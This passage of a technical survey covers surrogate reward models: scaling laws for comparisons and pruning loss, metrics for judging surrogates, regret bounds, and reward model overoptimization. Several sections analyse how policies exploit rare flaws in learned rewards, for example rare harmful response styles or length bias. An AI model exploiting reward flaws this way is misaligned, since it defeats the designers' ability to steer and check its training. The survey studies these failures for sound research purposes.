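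The limit from K also has a short proof. Let R be the reward of the chosen response and μ the average reward. Under the starting policy, the average of exp(t(R − μ)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for any t > 0. A standard inequality then limits the gain of any policy within the budget to at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K).

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the limit from M by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair once. With 300,000 comparisons, the policy can completely rank about 774 responses and pick the best suitable one. The upper limit uses far more responses, 600,000. But taking a square root only halves the logarithm of the number of responses, so for large budgets the two limits differ by a factor of about √2.

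Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true evaluator and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as surrogates. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them up, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained surrogates on anywhere from 600 to all 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. Each surrogate picked the best of N responses, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored the choice. They recorded the highest average true reward over all values of N for each surrogate.

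For the smallest surrogate, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak reward, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. Across all three surrogate sizes, the √(log M) curve explained 97.0 to 99.2 percent. When the verdicts were randomized in another test, which reversed about a third of them, this curve still explained about 95 to 96 percent for the two smaller surrogates.

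If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 to 30,000 comparisons raises it by only 13 percent, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by another 11 percent. Doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, so a designer who started with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion. The fitted curves include a constant, so the percentages for a real surrogate would differ somewhat. Ten times more data also raises the supportable KL budget, but only by log 10, or about 2.3. Optimizing the policy beyond that budget risks lowering the true reward.

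The experiment is better evidence for diminishing returns than for the exact formula. A curve based on log M fits the smallest surrogate almost as well, at 99.0 percent, and slightly better when the verdicts are random. The theory also assumes that a comparison gives no information about other responses. If so, the surrogate should not have improved on the test responses, which were all new to it. It did improve, because a neural network can learn features that good responses share. So the formula seems to describe the pattern well but not fully explain it.

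Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so a larger M meant more prompts, and their results do not show the value of more comparisons for the same prompts. They also used the true evaluator to find the best N, and a designer would have to do the same to get the same gain. They tested best-of-N selection and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but they did not train a policy. Their theory assumes that nobody uses the rewards to choose the pairs, so active learning might do better than the formula predicts.

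The same law probably doesn't hold for layer splitting or pruning. Nearby configurations usually have similar results in those cases, so measuring one also helps predict its neighbors.

### Using records from another language model

With a suitable formula, a surrogate for pruning can need remarkably few measurements. Cheng and colleagues predict the rise in loss as

A · ((1 − d)/0.3)^γ

where d is the share of weights that remain. A depends on the model's size, its original loss and the amount of text it was trained on. At d = 0.7 the rise is simply A. For mathematics they estimated γ at 3.75, so lowering d to 0.6 makes the rise about three times as large. The formula has five adjustable numbers for each kind of problem.

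They fitted the formula to nine versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, and tested it on other versions. With 9, 18 and 36 measurements, the typical error was 0.25, 0.20 and 0.19 nats for mathematics, and 0.30, 0.17 and 0.17 nats for code. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first 18 measurements. A more flexible method, with a separate regression for each pruning level, could not be fitted with nine measurements, but it did slightly better than the formula with 36.

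The fitted numbers did not carry over to OLMo-2, another open family. These are the average errors on OLMo-2, in nats per token:

| Prediction | Mathematics | Code | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitted to Pythia | 0.72 | 1.88 | 0.38 |
| No change from pruning | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Formula refitted to OLMo-2 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.062 |

An error of 0.72 nats means the predicted perplexity is off by a factor of about 2, and an error of 1.88 means a factor of about 6.6. Assuming pruning did no damage would have been far more accurate. The formula needed new coefficients, but its form was reusable, and refitting took only 12 measurements, from six versions of OLMo-2 at two pruning levels each.

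Changing the pruning method caused a similar problem. The original Pythia measurements came from removing the smallest weights. Wanda, which selects weights based on both their size and the size of their input activations, does much less damage. When Cheng and colleagues applied the old coefficients to Pythia models pruned with Wanda, the errors were 0.19 to 0.27 nats, again worse than predicting no change.

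Even within one family, a larger model can fall outside the range of the fitting data. The largest Pythia model in that data had 1.4 billion parameters. For a version with 6.9 billion, a formula-like regression on size, training and original loss had an error of 0.23 nats on mathematics. Using the median result of the smaller models at each pruning level as the prediction gave an error of 0.05 nats. The regression used more information about the model but did worse because it had to extrapolate.

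A single measurement of a new model does not reliably adapt the formula to it. When Cheng and colleagues adjusted the formula to each new Pythia model using one measurement at 10 percent pruning, the predictions did not improve. Such light pruning changes the loss so little that noise can hide the difference between a fragile model and a robust one. The new records have to include enough pruning to cause measurable damage.

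## How can one tell whether the surrogate is accurate enough?

The usual check is to compare the surrogate's predictions with true results that it did not see in training. There are several ways to score the comparison, and they can disagree about which surrogate is best:

- The mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, |f̂(x) − f(x)|.
- The mean squared error averages the squares of the misses.
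- Spearman's rank correlation ignores the size of the misses and compares only the order. For n configurations without ties it is 1 − 6·Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a configuration's true rank and its predicted rank. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
- The selection loss is the true result of the surrogate's favorite minus the true result of the best configuration. For a single choice, it equals the regret.

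Here are three invented surrogates that predict the perplexity of five pruned models:

| Configuration | True perplexity | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Surrogate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 7.6 |

| Measure | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Surrogate C |
|---|---|---|---|
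| Mean absolute error | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Mean squared error | 0.17 | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| Rank correlation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Selection loss | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

Surrogate A has by far the smallest errors, but it is the only one that picks the wrong configuration. A low average error therefore does not guarantee low regret. Surrogate B is always off by 1, but it still picks the right configuration because every configuration gets the same penalty.

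Surrogate C finds the best configuration even though its ranking is useless. Without configuration 1, it would pick configuration 5, for a selection loss of 2.4. A reinforcement learning policy faces different options in each state, so a designer should average the selection loss over many sets of options the policy could face. This requires test records grouped by state. For layer splitting, an engineer could measure all 15 reachable splits under each of 20 channel conditions. At a minute and a half each, the 300 measurements would take about seven and a half hours.

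Computing these measures on the final reward is also safer than computing them on the surrogate's raw prediction. A constant error like B's is harmless when the reward adds a load term, but not when the reward divides by the pruning ratio, as PPF's does. For example, if the true divergence is 0.10 at 20 percent pruning and 0.20 at 40 percent, the reward is −0.5 in both cases. If the surrogate overestimates each divergence by 0.02, the rewards become −0.60 and −0.55, and heavier pruning wrongly appears better.

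### Which records to hold out

A test is informative only if the test records differ from the training records about as much as the policy's inputs will. With a random split, the test records may hardly differ from the training records.

For PPF, Ma and colleagues tested the surrogate on 20 percent of their 775 masks. The masks form a grid, and most have four neighbors, each one step away in target ratio or scaling factor. If they picked the test masks at random, the chance that all four neighbors of a test mask were also in the test set is 0.2⁴, or about 0.2 percent, so nearly every test mask had at least one neighbor in the training data.

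The reported error of less than 0.0011 shows that the surrogate can fill gaps in the grid. That is a fair test for PPF's agent, which never leaves the grid, but it gives little idea of how the surrogate would handle a new importance formula. Ma and colleagues could have tested this by training it on the masks from two formulas and testing it on the third. Someone building a layer-splitting surrogate could similarly hold out all records from the worst radio conditions.

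A simple baseline that copies the result of the most similar training record can reveal whether a test is too easy. Sun and colleagues tried a version of this with GPT-3.5 on MAWPS, one of their sets of arithmetic problems. For each test question, they found the most similar training question and used a prompt that had worked on it. GPT-3.5 then answered 85.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 85.5 percent when the trained surrogate chose from the same six prompts. The lookup worked about as well as the learned model for known prompts, but it cannot score a prompt that has no records.

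Holding out whole prompts is a harder test, and the surrogate's accuracy then depends heavily on the language model. The table gives its accuracy at predicting whether an answer will be correct, after training on five prompts. The "guessing" columns give the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome:

| Language model and question set | Training prompts | Guessing | New prompts | Guessing |
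|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MAWPS | 96.0% | 66% | 80.3% | 66% |
| TigerBot, MAWPS | 95.0% | at least 78% | 49.6% | at least 59% |
| LLaMA2, GSM8K | 72.6% | at least 75% | 64.7% | at least 76% |

GPT-3.5 answers about 66 percent of the MAWPS questions correctly on average, with both the training prompts and the new ones. Always predicting success would therefore be wrong about 34 percent of the time. The surrogate avoids almost nine-tenths of those mistakes on the training prompts but only about four-tenths on the new ones.

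Sun and colleagues do not report TigerBot's share of correct answers, but it can be estimated roughly from their results for self-judging, in which a model checks its own answers. With the training prompts, TigerBot's verdicts were right 77.6 percent of the time, yet only 17.5 percent of the answers it accepted were correct. This is possible only if it answered at most about 22 percent of the questions correctly. The same reasoning gives at least 59 percent for the new prompts. The surrogate had apparently learned from the training prompts that TigerBot usually fails, and it applied this to new prompts with which TigerBot usually succeeds. When the surrogate predicted success on a new prompt, it was right 79.5 percent of the time, so most of its errors were successes it failed to predict.

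The TigerBot figures need some caution, because they are averages over several prompts and the paper contradicts itself about this model. It reports 66.9 percent correct answers for the best single new prompt but only 64.2 percent for always choosing a new prompt that works, which should be at least as high.

GSM8K contains harder problems that take several steps. With its best training prompt, LLaMA2 solves only 24.8 percent of them, so a program that always predicted failure would be right at least 75 percent of the time. The surrogate was less accurate than this baseline, at 72.6 percent, even on prompts it had seen.

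Sun and colleagues also held out entire question sets. They used surrogates trained on different sets to choose prompts for GPT-3.5 on MAWPS, with records from all six training prompts:

| Surrogate's training questions | Correct answers with the surrogate | Correct answers with one fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 89.4% | 71.8% |
| SVAMP | 79.0% | 71.6% |
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 69.3% |

The fixed prompt is the one with the best average result on the surrogate's training questions. The surrogate's advantage over it shrinks from about 18 points to 7 on another set of simple problems, and to 2 on questions from GSM8K. A random split of MAWPS would have shown only the 18-point advantage.

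### Do better test scores lead to better policies?

Researchers have tested the accuracy of reward models directly by training a policy with each of several reward models and comparing the results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) is an early example, and it introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. The researchers used nine popular reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, to train each copy to favor the highest-scoring response over another from the same group. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' responses without knowing which model had written which.

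The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the model they started from. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest at 340 billion parameters, gave no measurable improvement.

The best predictor of a policy's rating was the reward model's accuracy on individual pairs of responses labeled by people. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models that had written those responses, but the ranking's agreement with the human one had almost no correlation with the policy's rating. A reward model can rank the language models correctly just by recognizing which ones usually write better, whereas a policy learns from the differences between responses to the same prompt.

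The correlation with the policy's rating was highest, at 0.80, when Frick and colleagues scored each reward model by its accuracy in its weaker categories, such as coding or mathematics, instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

These correlations are less certain than they look. With nine policies, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.96. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures, so the best measure's correlation is probably partly due to luck. The policies were trained with DPO on a fixed set of responses, which gave them less opportunity to exploit flaws in the reward model than PPO would have.

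Later studies cast more doubt on plain accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5 for eight strong reward models that were well matched to the policy, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result works out to about −0.2, and for best-of-N selection it is about 0.35. Such small differences between policies may be mostly noise. If so, all eight reward models were good enough, and their benchmark rankings reflected differences that no longer mattered.

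*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. The rank correlation between its scores and PPO results was 0.37, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for two older benchmarks. The reported values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, and with so few, a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and finds that verdict accuracy poorly predicts the trained policy's quality. A stricter score that also measures whether the reasoning is sound correlated at 0.947 with policy quality on one benchmark. A reward model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring the longer response, will give wrong verdicts once the policy learns to write long responses. This test does not work for a surrogate that outputs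 only a number.

Accuracy on held-out records is therefore useful for rejecting bad surrogates, but it is a poor way to choose among good ones.

### Measuring the trained policy

The decisive check is to run the true evaluator on the trained policy's choices. This tests the surrogate on the inputs that training has made common, rather than on held-out records that someone selected in advance. It also measures the quantity the designer cares about, so the designer doesn't have to guess how prediction errors translate into lost reward.

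Checking a surrogate-trained policy against true rewards takes far less time than training with them. Suppose an engineer compares a surrogate-trained layer-splitting policy with a simple rule, such as always splitting at layer 8. Testing both under the same 100 channel conditions removes much of the noise. If the difference in reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 across conditions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.05, small enough to detect a gap of about 0.1. The 200 measurements would take about five hours, compared with more than 24 days for the original training run with measured perplexity.

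A smaller version of the check is worth repeating during training, because an earlier policy may have been better than the final one. Some systems automatically return to the true evaluator when the surrogate's accuracy drops. If the designer uses these measurements to choose the best policy, its final score should come from new measurements, because chance probably raised its score in the first round.

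Luck is an even bigger problem when the reported score is the surrogate's own prediction, because choosing the highest prediction favors configurations whose reward the surrogate overestimates. Suppose 100 configurations all have a true reward of −10, and the surrogate's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 predictions will be about −9.75 on average.

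This could affect one of PPF's main results. Ma and colleagues trained the agent once with the surrogate and once with divergences measured on a test set, and report that the best reward was 28.07 percent higher with the surrogate. That higher reward was probably only a prediction, because they describe the comparison as one between two ways of evaluating during training and do not mention measuring the surrogate's best configuration.

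The surrogate's errors could explain the gain if the reported 0.0011 is a squared error, but not if it is an absolute error. An absolute error of that size would change a reward of −0.5 by less than 1 percent at 30 percent pruning. A squared error of that size would mean a typical change of about 22 percent, so the best of up to 750 predictions could easily look 28 percent better without being better. The gain could also have other causes, such as ordinary variation between training runs. Measuring the winning model's divergence would have taken about 98 seconds and settled the question.

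The measured results for PPF's final models are valid whether or not the surrogate is accurate. However, PPF lacks a measured comparison between the agent trained on predictions and one trained on true rewards.

Direct evidence shows that quick estimates often pick the wrong candidate in model compression. In *CompressionBench* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), six AI coding agents compressed large language models to fit a storage limit. The agents often compared candidates by a local measurement, such as the error in one layer's output, before measuring the perplexity of the complete model. The complete measurement reversed 17 of 79 earlier rankings, about one in five. The local measurements served the same purpose as learned surrogates, though they were not learned.

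### Is the metric worth predicting?

All of these checks treat the true evaluator's result as correct. If that result is perplexity, a designer also needs to know whether lower perplexity makes the compressed model more useful. Several studies from 2026 found that it often does not. In each pair below, the first model has the lower perplexity:

| Compressed model | Perplexity | Accuracy on tasks |
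|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, 7 layers removed, one-shot search | 19.35 | 55.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B, 7 layers removed, block-selection search | 22.55 | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, 7 layers removed to minimize perplexity | 23.06 | 61.05% |
| Qwen3-8B, 7 layers removed to preserve answers | 993.99 | 60.99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, standard quantization, 12 GiB | 3.55 | 46.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, compressed by a coding agent, 8 GiB | 4.28 | 61.3% |

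The first two pairs come from *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven methods of choosing which layers to remove. When all seven methods were used to minimize perplexity, the models with lower perplexity tended to have lower accuracy in five of six settings. The median rank correlation was −0.27, where a positive value would mean that lower perplexity went with higher accuracy. Each setting had only seven models and one random seed, so this is weak evidence that low perplexity harms accuracy. But it does suggest that perplexity is a poor guide to accuracy among models that a search has already optimized for low perplexity, which are the models a well-trained policy would be choosing between.

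Kim and colleagues made the second Qwen3-8B model by removing the layers that mattered least for preferring right answers to wrong ones on commonsense questions. Its perplexity was 43 times higher than the first model's, but its accuracy was nearly the same. This model had an advantage because the test questions resembled the ones used to choose which layers to remove. Its perplexity of nearly 1,000 suggests it would write ordinary text poorly.

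The last pair, from Zhong and colleagues, matters for surrogates that predict a divergence. They computed perplexity on text written by the original model, so the logarithm of the factor by which it rose estimates the KL divergence from the original's predictions. This was about 0.10 for the first model and 0.29 for the second. The second model was therefore about three times as far from the original, but its accuracy was 15 percentage points higher. With 150 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A reward based on a divergence, like PPF's, could therefore have the same weakness as one based on perplexity.

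*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) explains how perplexity and accuracy can diverge. On a multiple-choice question, the model picks the option to which it gives the highest probability, so accuracy depends only on which option ranks first, whereas perplexity depends on the probabilities themselves. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and the wrong one 0.10, and compression lowers these to 0.04 and 0.01. The model still answers correctly, although its perplexity on the right answer is ten times higher. If compression instead changes probabilities of 0.30 and 0.29 to 0.28 and 0.30, perplexity on the right answer rises by only 7 percent, but the model now gets the question wrong. In the study, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible ending for a passage,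 to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

A single perplexity figure also hides which abilities have suffered. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, used a language model to decide how much to prune each layer of two Qwen3 models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and FreebaseQA asks for specific facts:

| Model | Perplexity | MMLU | FreebaseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
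| Qwen3-8B, original | 9.72 | 77.4% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, 43% of weights removed | 19.06 | 56.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 13.64 | 71.3% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, 46% of weights removed | 39.40 | 44.4% | 2.1% |

The smaller model lost nearly all of its ability to recall facts but kept more than half of its MMLU score. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) reports a similar split in language models compressed for financial work. Perplexity ranked the compression methods correctly for classification tasks but not for numerical question answering. GPTQ, a common quantization method, had better perplexity than the competing method AWQ but did worse on every measure of numerical question answering.

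Perplexity can still distinguish usable models from unusable ones. When Zhong and colleagues used GPTQ to fit Qwen3.8-27B into 8 GiB, its perplexity rose from 3.22 to 7.48 and its accuracy fell from 74 to under 5 percent. By contrast, the perplexity of the agents' lowest-perplexity models for the six tasks was on average only 3.4 percent higher than that of the originals, and their accuracy averaged 77.3 percent, compared with 79.6 percent for the originals. Perplexity is less reliable between these extremes, when it has risen noticeably but the model still works.

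A perfect surrogate for perplexity would have chosen the first model in all three pairs above. Before collecting thousands of evaluation records, a designer can test for this problem by measuring both perplexity and task accuracy on a few dozen reasonably good configurations. If the two are only weakly related, the surrogate should predict something closer to the goal. Accuracy is noisy when measured on a small set of questions, and 150 questions leave an uncertainty of several points. The margin by which the model scores the right answer above the wrong ones changes more smoothly and can be measured with fewer questions. But a policy trained on that margin alone might accept a model like the second Qwen3-8B, so the designer would still need to measure the finished model's perplexity.

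## When do the surrogate's errors change the learned policy?

Surrogate errors that are small on every input cause only limited regret. If the surrogate reward is never off by more than ε, the regret is at most 2εH, where the discounted horizon H is the sum of the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … over the steps of an episode.

### A guarantee based on the largest error

Let J(π) be the true return of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) its return according to the surrogate. Each step adds an error of at most ε, multiplied by that step's discount weight, so the two returns differ by at most εH. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives this as part of a standard result called the simulation lemma, with H = 1/(1 − γ) for a task that never ends. Now let π* be the best policy and π̂ the policy with the highest surrogate return:

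1. J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + εH, because the surrogate underrates the best policy by at most εH.
2. Ĵ(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π̂), because no policy has a higher surrogate return than π̂.
3. Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π̂) + εH, because the surrogate overrates π̂ by at most εH.

Putting the three together gives J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2εH. If training stops before it reaches the highest surrogate return, the shortfall adds to the bound.

The full lemma also covers errors in predicting the next state. Because these errors compound, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives them an extra multiplier. A surrogate that predicts only the reward avoids that term. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a sharper version of the lemma, but it gives the same εH when the next states are exact. A better guarantee therefore requires knowing more about the errors than their maximum size.

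In layer splitting, an episode has five steps and γ is 0.99, so H is about 4.90. The load term is exact, so any error in perplexity carries over unchanged to the reward. With an error of 0.05, the bound would be 2 × 0.05 × 4.90, or about 0.49.

But the guarantee does not hold here, because the 0.050 that Chen and colleagues report is the mean absolute error, not the maximum. Suppose they tested the surrogate on a fifth of their records, about 1,944. One error as large as 2.4 would then be consistent with both the mean absolute error and mean squared error, provided the other errors were all close to 0.05. With ε = 2.4, the bound would be about 23.5, which is too large to be useful.

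### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose a designer is choosing among 1,000 configurations, and the surrogate scores 999 of them exactly but overrates the other by 1. The mean error is only 0.001. If the overrated configuration's true score is less than 1 below the best, the surrogate ranks it first and the policy learns to choose it. The regret could be almost 1, about 500 times what the formula would give using the mean error instead of the maximum.

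An average error can bound the regret if it is taken over the right inputs. The regret is at most H times the sum of two averages: how much the surrogate underrates the inputs the best policy visits, and how much it overrates the inputs the learned policy visits. In the example, the learned policy visits only the overrated configuration, so the second average is 1, but a test on randomly chosen records gives that configuration a weight of one in a thousand.

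In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) work out when a surrogate with low average error can still lead to a policy with high regret, which they call an error-regret mismatch. They measure average error as a fraction of the range of true rewards, and scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if every surrogate with an average error of at most ε on it leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

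Any distribution that includes every combination of state and action is safe if ε is small enough. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · (min D) · L

Here the range of J is the difference in return between the best and worst policies, the range of R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, and min D is the probability of the rarest state and action in the data. If the agent chooses among 1,000 equally common configurations in a single state, min D is 0.001 and the factors involving γ and the ranges cancel. Keeping the regret below 0.1 then requires an average error below about 0.007 percent of the reward range. This threshold can't be loosened much, because one badly placed error can break the guarantee at an average of 0.01 percent.

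Usually the designer has a surrogate with average error below some fixed ε and wants to know whether the data were good enough. If a bad policy's inputs make up less than ε of the data, a surrogate can give those inputs the highest reward, be exact everywhere else, and still have an average error below ε. The bad policy then has the highest surrogate reward, so the data distribution is unsafe.

Sometimes no distribution is safe. If ε is 1 percent and there are more than 100 bad policies that share no inputs, at least one must account for less than 1 percent of any dataset. Fluri's example is a chatbot that can give the same harmful answer in many languages or styles, such as with an emoji in place of every space. A surrogate might learn to penalize the common versions but still give a high reward to a rare one.

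### Does a penalty for moving away from the starting policy help?

Many designers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Fluri and colleagues prove that, with such a penalty, a sufficiently accurate surrogate guarantees that training will improve on the starting policy, provided that the data include every state and action and the starting policy is not already the best one under the true reward minus the penalty. It does not guarantee that the trained policy will be close to the best one.

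Their negative result also holds with a penalty. If the inputs of a worst possible policy are rare enough in the data, some surrogate with a low average error will still lead to high regret. How rare they must be depends on the penalty and its strength.

They prove a similar theorem for RLHF, where the penalty is the KL divergence and the comparisons come from the starting policy's responses. These data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad response that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Language models spread tiny probabilities over an enormous number of responses, so this condition is probably common.

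The KL penalty does little to keep the policy from favoring rare responses that the surrogate overrates. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/0.1) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a bad response has a starting probability of one in a billion, and the surrogate scores it 2.5 points above all the others. Its probability is multiplied by about 72 billion relative to the others, so it ends up with almost 99 percent of the total, but the error of 2.5 adds only 0.0000000025 to the surrogate's average error on the starting policy's responses. Rarer responses contribute less to the average error, while the extra reward needed to overcome the penalty grows only with the logarithm of their rarity.

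These are all worst-case results. They prove that a harmful surrogate can exist, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one. Fluri notes that deep learning often does much better than the worst case, and leaves open how many failures in practice have this cause.

### Why the winner is usually overrated

Choosing the option with the highest prediction favors overrated options even when the surrogate's errors are random. If N options are equally good and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution, the chosen option is overrated on average by about 1.5 standard deviations for N = 10, 2.5 for N = 100 and 3.2 for N = 1,000. This average grows slowly, roughly as √(2 log N), as in the data scaling law of Aouad and colleagues.

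If the options really are equally good, this costs nothing except an inflated forecast. Regret arises when they differ. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where true rewards and errors both follow bell curves and are independent. If the average reward and the average error are both zero, an option with a predicted reward of x has an expected true reward of

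x · Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

The table applies this formula to the best of 1,000 options whose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1:

| Standard deviation of the errors | Winner's predicted reward | Winner's true reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 1.79 |

When the surrogate's errors are as large as the real differences between candidates, half of the winner's apparent advantage comes from error. The winner is still much better than average, and its true reward keeps rising as the number of candidates, N, grows. Errors like these reduce the gain from optimization but never cause overoptimization, in which the true reward falls.

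Rare, large errors behave differently. Suppose the surrogate is exact for most responses, but one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw that earns a surrogate reward of 10, although its true reward is 0, the average. The mean error is only 0.01. If the policy picks the response with the highest surrogate reward out of N, the true reward rises and then collapses:

| Responses to choose from | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Average true reward |
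|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The surrogate is the same in every row. It is useful for choosing among 100 responses and worthless for choosing among 10,000.

### The founding experiment on overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Having people judge every policy would have been too expensive, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT as the true evaluator. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained surrogates with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each surrogate, using either best-of-N selection or PPO, and tracked the true reward along the way.

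They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The true reward, measured from its starting level, followed two simple formulas:

- Best-of-N selection: R = d · (α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·log d)

The coefficient α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends downward. For best-of-N selection, the reward peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, and the improvement is gone at d = 5. Halving β would double both the peak reward and the distance to it. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

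Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then found that it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger surrogates had a smaller β, so the policy's true reward could rise further before it began to fall. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the surrogate's size. More training data also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, although the coefficients changed less regularly with data than with size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, surrogates of every size were barely better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help.

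A policy with six billion parameters started out better than the smaller policy and gained less from training, but the true reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Improvement and overoptimization both took far more KL divergence with PPO than with best-of-N selection, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to the policy's responses moving away from the surrogate's training data. For example, a surrogate may keep rewarding longer answers even after extra length stops helping. If the surrogate's errors were independent and normally distributed, the true reward would keep rising instead.

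The main limitation is that the true evaluator was also a reward model, built on the same GPT-3 architecture as the surrogates. The experiment therefore measures the gap between a surrogate and its evaluator, but not the gap between the evaluator and what people want. It is a good match for a designer whose true evaluator is an LLM judge.

### What later experiments confirmed and corrected

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate surrogate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and two related methods, which train the policy directly on labeled pairs. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the policy was allowed to move far from its starting point,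 the best result came after training on only a quarter of the data.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which has the same form as their best-of-N formula, fit about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula.

The role of policy size is less settled. Rafailov and colleagues found that the smallest model overoptimized almost immediately and the largest held up best. In DPO, however, the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy also means a better surrogate. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite with separate surrogates that wrote out their reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy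 after about 320, and smaller ones after about 460, near the end of the run. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence rather than equal numbers of steps, so their results may not conflict with these.

Raychev and colleagues trained policies to write stories. The true evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, and the surrogates had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Larger surrogates generally led to better policies, even when the surrogate was already larger than the policy.

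Accuracy on held-out pairs was a much worse guide to policy quality. Surrogates that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size than those that answered immediately, but the latter produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. One version of a reasoning surrogate, with 79.2 percent accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 percent. In another comparison, a policy trained with a reasoning surrogate reached a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. At the same step, a policy trained with an untrained model as the surrogate was rated 542, though that model's verdicts were only about 60 percent accurate. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had also found that reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies.

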